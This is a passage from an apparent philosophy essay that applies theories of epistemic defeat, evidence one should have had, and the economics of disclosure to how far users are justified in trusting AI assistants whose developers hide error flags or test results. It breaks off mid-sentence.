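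In the other case, Masha tells Clarence that her department will have a job opening. Victor, the head of the department, then tells him that the department has cancelled the search. Clarence hates Victor so much that nothing could make him believe anything Victor says. Surely Clarence is no longer justified in expecting a job opening, but he has no process available that would change his mind. Similarly, suppose the assistant displays its flags and the user knows what they mean, but has an incurable contempt for warnings. On Goldman's account, this prejudice would keep her trust justified.

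Beddor suggests that a belief is defeated when the person has a good enough reason to give it up. This account gets both cases right, but reliabilists hope to explain justification without terms such as "good reason". According to *Reliabilism and Defeat*, philosophers have generally responded to the difficulty by rejecting or seriously modifying reliabilism, or by concluding that defeat is impossible or rarer than people assume.

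### Graham and Lyons's repair

Graham and Lyons think that Goldman asked the wrong question. They ask what the other process would give the person a warrant to believe, whether or not she would believe it. On their definition, she has a warrant for a claim if two conditions hold:

1. A process good enough to justify beliefs is available to her.
2. If she used it, starting only from states she is already in, it would probably produce that claim as its output.

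A person has a defeater for her belief if she has a warrant for thinking that the belief is false or that her grounds for it are inadequate. Harry's prediction concerns only what Unger would advise, so it gives him no warrant for thinking either. Clarence has heard Victor's news, and ordinary learning from what people say would lead to the conclusion that there is no job, even if Clarence would never accept it.

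Evidence that is merely nearby doesn't count, because only states she is already in do. Graham and Lyons observe that without this limit, an unopened encyclopedia would give her a warrant for everything written in it. They also allow availability to come in degrees. Chuck believes that he has never owned a weapon, having forgotten that his parents gave him some throwing stars in the 1980s. His justification is greatly reduced if he would remember them after three seconds' thought, but only slightly reduced if remembering would take long concentration and watching a few ninja films.

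Graham and Lyons call this a sketch. It needs a theory of the justification a person can have for a claim she doesn't believe. Frise argues in *Upping the Ex Ante Problem for Reliabilism* that the main reliabilist theory of such justification fails. If he is right, Graham and Lyons may need a different account of warrants.

### Closed models and open weights

On all of these accounts of defeat, including Goldman's and Graham and Lyons's, a user of a closed model has no defeater. The flag is in a log on the developer's server, and she could not discover it by thinking about what she has already seen. Durán's theory similarly allows someone to keep using a reliability indicator unless a better one is "epistemically available" to her and would make her give up her belief. The flags are available in this sense to an engineer with access to the log, but not to the user, so the engineer could have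 a defeater that the user lacks even if both believe the same answer.

Suppose the user runs an open model on her own computer and has downloaded a probe that someone has tested on tax questions. She could check the answer in a minute but doesn't. Like the closed log, the score she would get does not count against her belief on Goldman's account, because running the probe would be gathering new evidence, which he excludes. On Graham and Lyons's account, the score is not a defeater either, because she is not yet in any state that carries the information. If she had run the probe last week and would remember the bad score after a moment's thought, she would be like Chuck, and her justification would be much weaker.

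So until she runs the probe, a score she could get in a minute affects her justification no more than a score on a server she can never reach. Anyone who finds this hard to accept must argue that she should have run the probe.

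## Can users lose justification through evidence they should have had?

In one version of the tax case, the user's firm requires staff to switch on the display of flags, and she has never bothered. The latest answer carries a flag she has not seen, so neither Goldman nor Graham and Lyons would count it against her belief. Many people would still say she should not believe the answer. Defenders of normative defeat say she has lost her justification.

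### Two phenomena with one name

Jennifer Lackey uses the term "normative defeater" differently. As Graham and Lyons explain her view, a claim is a normative defeater for a person's belief if the person's evidence justifies accepting the claim, she ought to accept it, and it would count against the belief if she did. Lackey's example is Alice, whose optometrist is usually reliable but wrongly tells her that her eyesight is almost useless. Alice dismisses this for no good reason, walks out, sees a car accident and believes that there was one. The equivalent in the tax case is a user who sees the flag, knows what flags mean, and refuses to conclude that the answer is doubtful.

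Graham and Lyons deny that there are normative defeaters of this kind. Graf (2025), in *The No Defeater Clause*, agrees with Lackey that Alice's belief is defeated but thinks that what the optometrist told her defeats it directly, regardless of what she should then have believed. If so, her case is ordinary defeat by evidence she has. The accountant who never switched on the display has no such evidence, and the rest of this section is about people like her. Sanford Goldberg is the main defender of normative defeat in this sense.

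### When someone should have known

Goldberg (2017), in *Should have known*, gives three conditions. A person should have known that p when:

1. someone else is entitled to expect her to meet some epistemic standard, such as being up to date or having read a list;
2. she could meet that standard only if she knew that p;
3. she does not know that p.

The accountant meets all three conditions. Her manager is entitled to expect her to have checked the flags, she couldn't have checked them without learning that this answer has one, and she hasn't learned that. The manager doesn't need to know which answers are flagged.

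Goldberg traces many of these entitlements to shared practices. You are entitled to an expectation if you take part in a legitimate practice and nobody could challenge the expectation without challenging the practice or its standards. A practice is legitimate only if it is ongoing or recognised and its standards are widely acknowledged and free of serious challenge. In an example that Madison discusses, Melissa's town collects rubbish on Wednesdays, so when she puts her bins out on Tuesday night, she is entitled to expect the crew to empty them.

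Goldberg holds, controversially, that a person can meet the three conditions even when, given her evidence, she was in no position to know. For example, if a day-care worker loses a child on an outing and has no way of finding out where the child is, the parents can still say that the worker should know. This seems to break the rule that "ought" implies "can". Goldberg replies in a note to *Should have known* that "should" here often tracks what others rightly expect of a person, and he sees no reason to limit such expectations to what that person can do. He also says that a person who should have known is not always to blame for her ignorance.

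Madison thinks Goldberg has confused what we may expect of people with what they ought to do. If a trustworthy local tells you that a stranger grew up in the town, you are entitled to expect the stranger to know the best restaurants, even if the stranger in fact arrived yesterday and has no obligation to know them. Similarly, if the rubbish truck blows up on its way to Melissa's street and kills the crew, she is still entitled to expect empty bins, but it is not true that the crew ought to have emptied them. Goldberg suggested in correspondence that being entitled to expect something of a person entails that she ought to do it. Madison replies that nothing in Goldberg's account of entitlement implies this.

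This dispute leaves the accountant's case alone, because she could have had the evidence by changing a setting.

### The ceiling on justification

How much justification does she lose? Goldberg's *On the Epistemic Significance of Evidence You Should Have Had* (2016) sets two limits. A belief can be no more justified than it is on the evidence the person has, and no more justified than it would have been if she had also had the evidence she should have had. The lower limit applies. If E is her evidence, M is the missing evidence she should have had, and J measures how well evidence justifies p, then

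justification for p ≤ the smaller of J(p, given E) and J(p, given E and M).

If we measure justification by probability, the tax case gives these ceilings:

| Answer | Should she have had the flag data? | On her evidence | With the missing evidence | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Yes | 90% | 47% | 47% |
| Flagged | No | 90% | does not apply | 90% |
| Unflagged | Yes | 90% | 98% | 90% |
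| Unflagged | No | 90% | does not apply | 90% |

Evidence that a user should have had but didn't can lower the ceiling on her justified confidence but can't raise it. If she should have had the flag data, her ceiling is 47% for the 15% of answers that were flagged and stays at 90% for the rest. Her ceilings across all 1,000 answers therefore average about 84% (0.15 × 0.47 + 0.85 × 0.90), although 90% of the answers are right. Goldberg can say that this shortfall is the user's penalty for not looking.

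If her firm expected her only to read a document giving the 47% figure, and not to find out which answers were flagged, the ceiling would stay at 90%.

Goldberg argues that evidence people should have had bears on their justification, whatever reasons they had for thinking it would be harmless. He calls this Epistemic Strict Liability. The ceiling is still 47% even if a colleague whom the accountant has every reason to trust tells her that the flags never turn up anything useful.

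### Benton's objections

Benton (2016), in *Knowledge and Evidence You Should Have Had*, points out that under the ceiling principle, the accountant's justification cannot fall when she finally switches on the display and sees the flag, because it had already fallen to 47% before she looked. This is odd because we would expect seeing the flag to lower her justification.

Benton suggests Goldberg might reply that the user's justification falls part of the way at first and the rest of the way when she sees the flag. But the principle doesn't determine how far it falls each time, and a partial fall would leave her justification above the ceiling. A better reply, which Benton also mentions, is that justification is not simply probability on the evidence a person has. Someone who discovers that her assistant was unreliable all along learns that her position was already worse than she thought,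 and it need not have worsened when she found out.

Another objection concerns where the expectations come from. Professor X always returns her referee reports within a week, so people who know this reasonably expect the next one within a week too. If it is late, she hasn't broken any rule. Goldberg anticipated something like this, noting that most footballers run fast but the rules of football don't entitle anyone to expect that of a player. Benton accepts the difference between predicting what someone will do and holding her to it, and asks what it takes for a practice to generate expectations of the second sort. With new tools this is often hard to say. If most of the accountant's colleagues used the display and her firm had no rule about it, they might come to expect the same of her, but it is doubtful that she would violate anything by not using it.

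Benton also argues that "you should have known" can be a fair criticism when there was no evidence to find. Many philosophers hold that people should assert only what they know. If the accountant tells a client flatly that a deduction is allowed, and it isn't, the client can say "you should have known" because the accountant shouldn't have spoken so confidently. This is true even if nobody has ever built an error detector for her assistant. The criticism alone doesn't show that she should have had some further evidence, so it doesn't establish normative defeat.

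In Benton's last case, you are in the pub with Blake when a friend texts you that Blake is in the park. You haven't read the text, though arguably you should. You still know where Blake is, because Blake is in front of you. If you had only a note from Blake saying "off to the pub", the unread text might well defeat your belief that Blake is there. Benton concludes that whether missing evidence defeats a belief can depend on whether the person already knows, and that defeat then cannot help to explain why someone fails to know.

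A defender of the ceiling has a fairly good answer. If you can see Blake across the table, adding one mistaken text to your evidence hardly changes how well it supports your belief, so the ceiling hardly moves. The same text makes a much bigger difference if your evidence is a note. Similarly, an unseen flag would matter less if the accountant had also read the rule on the tax authority's website. The strength of the evidence explains the difference, and we don't need to decide first whether she knows.

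### Criticising the belief without denying its justification

Some philosophers reject normative defeat altogether. Nottelmann's *Against normative defeat* (2021) argues that normative defeat would be stranger than people realise, and that the alleged cases are better described as lucky or undeserved justification or knowledge. On that view, the accountant still has justification for believing the answer, even though she doesn't deserve it.

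Matheson's *Evidentialism & Normative Expectations* develops an alternative in more detail, starting from one of Goldberg's examples. Jackie and Jill keep a shopping list on the fridge, and each expects the other to read it before going shopping. Jackie last looked three days ago, when it listed only apples. She buys apples and comes home without milk. Goldberg thinks something was wrong with both her behaviour and her belief that they needed only apples, and Matheson agrees.

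They disagree about what was wrong with it. Matheson, an evidentialist, counts Jackie's belief as justified because it fits the evidence she has. But a belief is *robustly* justified only if the person has also been responsible in gathering evidence about the matter. Neither Jackie's belief nor the accountant's meets this condition.

Robust justification is not necessary for knowledge. Matheson imagines Sally, who avoids all news of a football match so that she can watch a recording of it. When a spiteful friend blurts out the score, Sally knows it, despite her efforts not to find out.

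Matheson raises several objections to Goldberg's view. It treats evidence unevenly, since a person must have evidence for it to support her beliefs but not for it to defeat them. It also implies that two people with exactly the same evidence can differ in what they are justified in believing, because others expect different things of them. And it leaves Jackie with no sensible alternative to believing. If belief is wrong for her, she should presumably suspend judgement, yet all the evidence she has favours apples.

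The most awkward case for Goldberg is Lenny, a lawyer who has not done the research his clients are entitled to expect. His evidence suggests they are liable, but research would have shown they are not. The clients phone his office to dismiss him, then change their minds and phone again before he gets the message. On Goldberg's account, Lenny's belief that they are liable goes from unjustified to justified and back again, though he knows nothing about the calls. A reliabilist can accept that justification sometimes changes without the believer noticing, as when a server develops a fault. But a fault affects how likely the answers are to be true, while the calls have no bearing on whether Lenny's clients are liable.

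The expectations also seem to apply to people outside work. If the accountant repeats the assistant's answer to a neighbour over dinner, Goldberg's ceiling is still 47% because the accountant's firm has expectations about flags, even though the neighbour has none.

In *Normative expectations in epistemology*, Goldberg (2021) argues that explaining away the effect of such expectations has greater drawbacks than many philosophers appreciate, because the expectations are so common. He prefers normative defeat but does not claim to have vindicated it. Matheson avoids many of these drawbacks by conceding that the belief has an epistemic flaw. It is still disputed whether this flaw is a lack of the kind of justification that knowledge requires. The cases of Lenny and the neighbour suggest that it isn't.

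### Simion's criticism and her alternative

Mona Simion accepts that evidence people have missed can defeat their justification, but not that social expectations explain why. Goldberg bases epistemic standards on our practices of sharing information and acting together, which we would be irrational to give up. Simion (2024), in *Evidence You Should Have Had and Resistance*, asks us to imagine a society with no practice of sharing information about sexual assault, where nobody expects anyone to take a victim's word. Goldberg's account seems to imply that people there can ignore what victims say and remain justified in thinking the attackers innocent. Goldberg might point out that victims' testimony is highly reliable. Simion answers that his account also requires a practice to serve cooperation, and sharing this testimony might not do so in a sufficiently sexist society.

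A milder version of the problem could arise with AI. If hospitals came to assume that nobody reads published accuracy figures, nobody would expect a hospital to have read them. On Goldberg's account, widespread carelessness might then protect each hospital's justification.

Simion also objects that Goldberg's account blurs two failures. One detective barely glances around a crime scene and misses the evidence against the butler. Another finds conclusive evidence but refuses to believe the butler is guilty because they are friends. Both fall short of what we expect of detectives, but only the second resists evidence he has. But the ceiling principle can separate them. If both believe the butler is innocent, the second detective's belief exceeds what his own evidence supports, while the first's exceeds only what he would have been justified in believing after a proper search.

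For Simion, a defeater is a fact that a person is in a position to know and that makes her belief less probable on her evidence. She is in a position to know a fact if someone of her type could easily take it in without anything else having to happen first. For example, you are not in a position to know what is going on next door, only to *come* to know it, because you would first have to walk round and look.

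On this account, evidence can count even if it never enters a person's mind. Bill, a sexist scientist, stops listening whenever a woman talks about science, so he doesn't take in Mary's proof that his experiment was flawed. Simion says that Bill was in a position to know what Mary told him, and that his belief in the result is unjustified. Likewise, a user who habitually ignores warnings would have a defeater if the flag were on her screen, even if she never noticed it. If the flag were in a closed server log, or behind a setting she had never touched, she would at most be in a position to come to know about it.

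That seems to excuse the accountant, but it also seems to excuse Simion's out-of-date doctor, since he too would have to go and read something. Simion contrasts him with Gerry, a layperson whose own doctor once told him that stress causes ulcers. On her account, Gerry's belief is justified and the doctor's is not, because a person's social role helps determine what type of knower he is. Doctors exist to treat people, and they can keep doing that well only if they keep up with their field, so the unread research counts against the doctor.

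Simion moves much closer to Goldberg by letting a role extend what someone is in a position to know. The doctor with an unopened journal then looks much like the person who could walk next door. The two accounts still differ on the source of the obligation, which Simion locates in the role's purpose. If a prejudiced society expects its judges to ignore some witnesses, that expectation creates no epistemic norm on her account. The accountant's case therefore depends on whether doing tax work properly includes checking flags. Her firm's rule is good but not conclusive evidence that it does.

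### Casual users, clinicians, organisations and developers

The contrast between the doctor and Gerry suggests that hidden evidence about an AI system could affect some users' justification and not others'. How well the evidence is hidden should also matter. A developer might keep a damaging test result secret, give it to anyone who asks, or publish it where few people read it.

A casual user is in much the same position as Gerry. She has no professional duty to study the system, and she can hardly ask for a test result she has no reason to think exists. Publishing the result changes this only if we can expect her to read and understand it. In another of Goldberg's examples, Yang gives Rodriguez a one-page shopping list and Rodriguez carelessly reads only part of it. Rodriguez should have known that they needed milk, because we can expect literate adults to read such a list. But Goldberg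 adds that this doesn't hold when a text is hard to read or takes special expertise to understand. We can likewise expect a casual user to read a plain warning next to an answer, but not a long technical evaluation report, so if she has never opened the report, she has not missed anything she should have known.

We expect more of clinicians. Graf observes that we expect a doctor who makes a diagnosis from a blood test to know how reliable such tests are and to be competent at interpreting them. By the same standard, a doctor who acts on alerts from a sepsis model should have some idea of how often they are wrong. After the University of Michigan published its finding that only about one alert in eight was correct, a doctor who relied heavily on the alerts without having heard of the finding was somewhat like the doctor with the outdated view of ulcers, although the cause of ulcers is common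 knowledge and this was one hospital's result. Before the finding was published, Epic's own figures were available to hospital administrators, and a nurse on a busy ward could reasonably leave it to them to ask.

The hospital itself has fewer excuses. It can question the supplier, make disclosure a condition of the contract, and test the model on its own records. This matters even if the supplier keeps its results secret, because of how Goldberg now defines normative defeat. As Matheson quotes the definition, what counts is the evidence a person *would have had* if she had done what others were entitled to expect. Nobody need have produced that evidence yet. If patients are entitled to expect a hospital to test a model before relying on it, a hospital that skips the test can lose its justification for trusting the model, even if no one anywhere has a bad result on file. (This assumes that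 organisations can have justified beliefs, a question that Goldberg leaves open.)

Keeping a reliability problem secret from outsiders makes no difference to whether the developer's own staff are justified in trusting the assistant. An engineer who has read the damaging test result has an ordinary defeater. A sales director who assures customers that the assistant is reliable without having read the file is in the same position as the accountant, or a worse one.

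Applying Goldberg's and Simion's accounts to roles in this way gives roughly the following results:

| | Secret | Available on request | Published but unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user | No loss | No loss | Loss only if the warning is plain and hard to miss |
| Clinician | No loss, on Simion's account | Loss if clinicians in that job normally ask | Loss if keeping up with the field includes reading it |
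| Deploying organisation | Loss if its own tests would have revealed the problem | Loss | Loss |
| Developer | Loss | Loss | Loss |

Matheson would accept most of these distinctions but describe them differently. He would say that people who haven't seen the evidence have beliefs that are justified, but not robustly so. The table assumes that the evidence is bad enough to matter. A report showing that an assistant is right 88% of the time instead of 90% would lower the ceiling by only two points.

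### Whether a developer's duty can become the user's

Suppose the developer had a duty to tell users about the flags and did not. That duty was the developer's, so its breach does not show that users should have known about the flags. If a user should have known something only because somebody else should have told her, then every successful cover-up would leave its victims with less justification, and the developer could cite its own silence as a reason users were wrong to trust it.

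Madison discusses Kevin Meeker's case of Amanda, who makes an emergency stop in a country whose people expect everyone, including visitors, to check under the doormat for messages. Nobody tells her about this custom, so a message under her doormat does not defeat her beliefs. Madison concludes that such an expectation matters only if the person has, or ought to have, evidence of it. If Amanda had heard about the custom and ignored it, a message under the mat could have defeated her beliefs.

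Much the same is true when a developer does disclose. Suppose its terms of service require users to check a website for known faults before relying on any answer. The developer may then expect them to have looked, but few will have read the terms, and Goldberg requires that the standards of a practice be widely acknowledged. A notice on the screen when a user first asks about tax would more plausibly change what she should know. Disclosure can therefore help create a duty for users if it reaches them, but a duty to disclose that the developer has ignored cannot.

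Suppose a self-employed tax adviser uses the assistant for her clients' returns. Her clients are entitled to expect her to know how often her tools go wrong on the kinds of question they bring her, but the developer conceals the figures. She seems to meet all three of Goldberg's conditions, and he allows that people can meet them even when they are in no position to know. On his account, the developer's secrecy could therefore deprive her of her justification, even though it is her clients, not the developer, who expect her to know. This is why the table's entry for a clinician facing secret evidence depends on whose account one accepts.

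Simion would presumably say that the adviser has no defeater, since she couldn't have obtained the figures however diligently she did her job. Madison would say that the clients' expectation is reasonable but that it isn't true that she ought to have known. These verdicts seem better. The clients can fairly complain that she vouched for answers whose reliability she had not established. As in Benton's example of the confident assertion, their complaint is about what she told them, and it would be just as fair if the developer had never collected any figures.

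### Whether a blameless user can lose justification

Goldberg's strict liability implies that someone can take reasonable care and still lose justification. His example is Minh, a lawyer who researched an area of law thoroughly last year. The law there rarely changes, and a trusted colleague wrongly assured him that it hadn't changed since. Minh's clients were entitled to expect him to check for himself, and on Goldberg's view the change he missed defeats his belief.

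Graf rejects strict liability and holds that a belief is undefeated if the person has good evidence that all the relevant evidence, including any she hasn't seen, supports the belief on balance, and if she bases the belief partly on that. In one of Graf's examples, Michael believes that we taste sweetness mainly with the tip of the tongue. He learned this at school, seemed to confirm it as a child, and has just looked it up in his old biology book. A quick web search would have shown him that it is a myth, but Graf thinks he is justified because he took care. In another example, Sarah believes a story in an unreliable tabloid without checking the source. Graf holds that her belief is unjustified, even though the columnist happens to be excellent and a full investigation would have supported her.

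Each account is therefore stricter than the other in some cases. If the accountant's trusted colleague had wrongly told her that the new version of the assistant had no flags to display, Goldberg would keep the ceiling at 47%, while Graf could say that the accountant had good reason to think she was missing nothing. But if she ignores the rule and the answer turns out to be unflagged, Goldberg's ceiling stays at 90%, because the evidence she neglected was favourable. Graf would judge her more harshly, because she has reason to think that there is relevant evidence she hasn't looked at, and no good reason to assume that it is favourable.

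Graf's account is more convincing on this point. Whether the accountant took proper care depends on what she did and what she had reason to think, and it would be strange if an entry in a log she never read made her careful. Graf's account also protects a casual user's justification fairly well when the system is closed. Unless something suggests that the developer is withholding bad news, the answers the user has checked give her some reason to think that the evidence she hasn't seen would not change her assessment of the system much.

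## Does knowing that something may be withheld give users reason to doubt?

Graf's defence of the casual user works only while nothing suggests that the developer is withholding bad news. Suppose the user notices that the developer publishes accuracy figures for law, medicine and programming, but none for tax. She still can't see any tax result, but she now has evidence that one may exist and be poor. This is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about the quality of her evidence or of how she formed her belief.

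The user has this evidence, unlike the flag in the server log. Harman's cases and the dispute over normative defeat concern evidence that people lack, so they don't apply here. An evidentialist has to count the fact that the figure is missing as part of the user's total evidence. On Graham and Lyons's account, that fact can also give her a defeater, because she could work out what it implies from what she already knows. How much doubt it justifies remains open.

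### Ballantyne's three arguments

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne argues in a 2015 article and the book *Knowing Our Limits* (2019) that reflecting on the evidence we lack can make our beliefs irrational. In one example, Sammy read a dozen articles and a couple of books on free will years ago, and believes it is compatible with determinism. She then finds several dozen books on the question in a library. She has never opened any of them, and some argue against her view.

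Ballantyne's *meta-defeater* argument assumes that evidence of a defeater relative to some body of evidence is a prima facie defeater relative to any body of evidence. Sammy has such evidence, since someone who had read only her opponents' books would have a defeater for her view. But the premise is too strong, because Harman's lottery argument shows that almost any uncertain belief has a defeater somewhere, so we learn very little by discovering that one exists. Someone who finds a good objection to an economic policy, and later a good objection to the opposite policy, hasn't discovered that nobody could have good evidence about either.

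The *overlooked defeater* argument is more modest. If Sammy has reason to think she has very likely missed a defeater, she has a defeater, and Ballantyne thinks the unread books give her such a reason. The weak point is the step from "I lack most of the evidence" to "I have probably missed a defeater". A philosopher who knows that heavy smoking causes lung disease may have read almost none of the medical research, but she has no reason to expect the rest of it to count against her belief. The tax user has likewise seen a tiny fraction of the developer's test results, but she needs some further reason to think the others contain bad news.

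According to the *doubtful fairness* argument, we have a defeater if we have reason to doubt that our evidence is a fair sample of all the evidence. A sample is fair, in Ballantyne's sense, if every possible sample of the same size was equally likely to be selected. Sammy's reading was not a fair sample in this sense, but it is not clear that it should have been. She would learn more from a dozen classic articles recommended by specialists on both sides than from a dozen chosen at random, many of them mediocre. One decisive argument can outweigh a hundred weak ones, so a random selection may be a poor guide to what all the arguments together support.

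This objection is weaker when the evidence is test results. Accuracy is a proportion, and a set with too many good results will overstate it, just as a poll of one party's members will overstate that party's support. The developer doesn't have to publish results at random, but if it picks them because they are favourable, the user has a reason to discount them.

A critic who rejects all three of Ballantyne's arguments defends a narrower one, which applies when a competent judge has considered evidence we lack and concluded that we are wrong. In the critic's example, Pat, a well-read 16-year-old, studies B. F. Skinner for months and becomes a convinced behaviourist. She then hears that Noam Chomsky, a competent judge, has attacked behaviourism and persuaded some psychologists and linguists, but she doesn't know what his criticisms are. She can't reasonably reply that behaviourism is true and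 so Chomsky must be mistaken, although she could dismiss a Victorian flat-earth treatise that way. The tax user would be in Pat's position if she heard that engineers who had read the test file would not use the assistant for their own returns. Readers of METR's review of Anthropic's risk report were in a similar position, since METR had seen examples that they had not.

### How much silence should count

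Often the user has no such witness and has only the missing figure to go on. Suppose she is 80% confident that the assistant is reliable about tax. She knows that the developer has tested it, and thinks the developer would publish the result with probability 0.9 if the assistant is reliable and 0.2 if it isn't. The probability of silence is then 0.1 if it is reliable and 0.8 if it isn't. By Bayes's theorem,

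P(reliable | silence) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.08 / 0.24 = 1/3.

She began with odds of 4 to 1 that the assistant was reliable. Silence is eight times as likely if the assistant is unreliable, so her odds fall to 1 to 2.

If the developer is 20% likely to publish its results regardless of whether the assistant is reliable, a user who was 80% confident that it is reliable should remain 80% confident when nothing is published (0.64 / 0.80 = 0.80). Even a very secretive developer therefore gives her no new reason for doubt if it withholds good and bad results equally often.

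She may also be unsure whether the developer has a tax result. If she thinks there is only a 30% chance that it ran the test, and keeps the other figures the same, the probability of silence is 0.73 for a reliable assistant and 0.94 for an unreliable one, so her confidence falls only to 76%.

Suppose a reliable assistant answers correctly 90% of the time and an unreliable one, like Ruth's, does so 40% of the time.

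| What the user knows | Confidence that the assistant is reliable | Chance that an answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Before she notices the silence | 80% | 80% |
| No published result; the developer publishes good and bad results equally often | 80% | 80% |
| No published result; 30% chance that a test took place | 76% | 78% |
| No published result; a test certainly took place | 33% | 57% |
| The same, but she then checks ten answers and nine are right | 99% | 90% |

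At 57%, she should still think the answer is more likely right than wrong, but she has too little reason to believe it outright. The silence gives her an undercutting defeater, just as Simon's remark gave one for Herbert's claim about swans.

The last row shows that her own checks can easily outweigh the silence. A reliable assistant is about 246 times as likely as an unreliable one to get exactly nine out of ten questions right. This assumes the ten questions resemble those she will ask later. Silence therefore matters most in areas where she has checked little or can't check at all.

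### Why silence might always be bad news

A user's conclusion from a developer's silence depends on how often developers publish good results and how often they publish bad ones. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that under some conditions sellers will disclose everything, because buyers will treat silence as bad news.

Suppose five developers sell assistants that are right 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of the time, and customers pay according to the accuracy they expect. If no developer publishes its accuracy, customers expect the average, 70%. The developers at 90% and 80% can charge more by publishing, so they do. Customers now expect 60% from the rest, so the developer at 70% publishes too. That leaves an average of 55%, and the developer at 60% publishes. Only the worst developer has nothing to gain from publishing, so customers can infer its accuracy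 from its silence. Economists call this process unraveling.

The unraveling argument assumes that every developer has a result and that customers know this. It also assumes that publishing costs nothing, and that customers can verify what they read and agree on which results are better. Customers must be suspicious enough of silence, and developers must expect them to be. The market for AI meets few of these conditions. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) note in *When Life Gives You AI* that unraveling is often incomplete in practice, because sellers disclose selectively, delay or bury bad news, or make their products harder to understand.

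Even a modest disadvantage to publishing can stop the process. Suppose publishing reveals trade secrets, and developers consider that loss equivalent to losing 8 points of expected accuracy. If customers expect 55% accuracy from silent developers, the developer whose assistant is 60% accurate prefers silence, since publishing would leave it with the equivalent of 52%. The developer at 70% still publishes, because 62% is better than 55%. Customers can then infer from a developer's silence only that its assistant is one of the worst two.

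But if customers assumed the worst and expected 50% from any silent developer, the developer at 60% would publish after all. Both outcomes are stable once customers expect them. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) gives a reason to expect the one with less disclosure. In its model, whenever partial disclosure is a possible equilibrium, full disclosure fails a test called neologism-proofness. Roughly, an equilibrium fails this test if some sellers could credibly explain their silence. In the example, the developers at 50% and 60% could say that they stayed silent because of the cost. Both would gain if customers believed them, and the developer at 70% would have no reason to do the same.

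### Whether people draw the inference

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the unraveling argument with a game. One player, the sender, saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. The other, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high. If everyone reasoned as Grossman and Milgrom supposed, senders would report every number above 1, and receivers would guess 1 whenever the sender said nothing.

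Senders reported favourable numbers but withheld unfavourable ones. Those who expected receivers to be less suspicious of silence withheld more, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not suspicious enough unless they had repeated feedback. Senders can therefore gain by withholding. For example, if receivers guess 2.5 after silence, a sender with a 2 does better to say nothing.

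AI users face a harder problem than these receivers, who knew that the sender had a number, knew the possible range and had to notice only one omission. Someone who asks an assistant about tax may never wonder whether a test result for tax questions exists. But if she has noticed that it is missing and has reason to expect a good developer to publish it, failing to draw the conclusion doesn't keep her trust justified. She is then more like Lackey's Alice, who dismissed what her optometrist told her, than like someone who can't get the evidence.

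People are also poor at estimating how common bad systems are, which they need to know to interpret a lack of disclosure. Erlei and colleagues had 330 people make 30 decisions about skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews. For each decision, they could rely on themselves or on one of ten simulated AI systems. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten were bad. Participants who saw no information about the systems overestimated the number of bad ones when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. Their estimates did not improve significantly, even though they learned after every decision whether it was correct.

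Other participants saw each system's test accuracy but not the quality of its training data. Every good system had high test accuracy, but so did a third of the bad ones. A system with high test accuracy therefore had an 88% chance of being good when three of the ten systems were bad, 67% when six were, and only 25% when nine were. A user faces the same difficulty when a developer publishes a flattering result and leaves out a less flattering one. To judge how far to trust the published result, she needs some idea of how often bad systems also get good results.

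### When the published score is the best of several

A developer can also withhold results by publishing only the best of several attempts, as Meta could when it tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena. In simulations for *The Leaderboard Illusion*, testing ten variants raised the highest score by about 100 points. A reader who suspects such selection usually doesn't know how many attempts there were, so she can't tell how much to subtract from the published score.

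In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) ask how many hidden attempts there could have been with a published lead still statistically significant. An ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level requires a lead of at least 1.64 standard errors. If the lead might be the best of 27 attempts, the most cautious correction raises this threshold to about 2.90. That is often too strict, because variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which makes it less likely that one of them scores well by chance. Under Yang and Chen's illustrative assumptions, 27 related variants require the same correction as between 5 and 19 independent ones. Outsiders can't observe how similar the variants were, so the method plots how many attempts the lead could withstand at each level of similarity.

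When the method was applied to the Open LLM Leaderboard, 391 of 394 leads between neighbouring models lacked statistical support even if nobody had hidden anything. Of the other three, one would lose its support if the developer had tried three or more variants. On a later version of the leaderboard, a lead of 3.01 standard errors remained supported under every adjustment shown. Suspicion of hidden testing was therefore decisive for only a few claims, because most of the leads were already too small to trust.

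### Does this defeat all trust?

Every source withholds something. Newspapers leave out most of what their reporters learn, doctors don't list their past mistakes, and no developer publishes every test. If knowing this were enough to defeat justified trust, hardly anyone would be justified in believing anything they were told.

The Bayesian calculation avoids this result because silence counts as evidence of bad news only to the extent that it is more likely when the news is bad. The user's initial 80% should also reflect her general knowledge that companies like to look good. She can't lower it again each time she recalls this, because recalling it gives her no new evidence. The same mistake would let someone reason her way out of every belief by repeatedly recalling the tiny chance that a lack of oxygen is impairing her thinking.

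A suspicion is strong enough to defeat her belief when it is specifically about this assistant and this kind of question, and the suspected problem is large enough to matter. If the developer published a tax figure with each of its last four releases but not with the latest, she has good reason to think that a reliable assistant would have come with one too. If she then learns that an outside firm tested the new version on tax, she can rule out the innocent explanation that nobody ran the test. In the example above, learning this alone lowers her confidence from 76% to 33%.

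When developers have to answer a question, their silence can be more informative. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a template for reporting tests, which includes a question about whether anyone ran an evaluation on earlier versions of a model and did not report it. A developer that leaves this question blank but fills in the rest of the form gives readers more reason for suspicion than a developer that was never asked.

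Rules about redaction can reduce users' reason to doubt. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses letting developers ask outside evaluators to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or third-party confidential material, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The evaluators would keep editorial control. If they enforced the rule, a gap in a report would be about as likely to hide good news as bad, and readers could mostly ignore it. Readers would have less reason to ignore gaps if developers decided for themselves what was commercially sensitive.

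### Lange's total evidence view

A user with a specific suspicion still has to decide what to do with the assistant's answer. Some philosophers hold that when we recognise someone as an authority on a subject, we should let their judgement replace our own reasons. Their main argument is that if the authority has a better record than we do, mixing in our own opinion tends to make us less accurate. Lange's *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) rejects this approach for AI, partly because a system's good record can lead users to assume that it has already considered everything they know. On Lange's total evidence view, the user should treat the answer as a weighty reason and combine it with the rest of her evidence.

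Lange also gives a more definite rule. The user should defer to a system with a well-established advantage over her, but withhold or reconsider her deference if:

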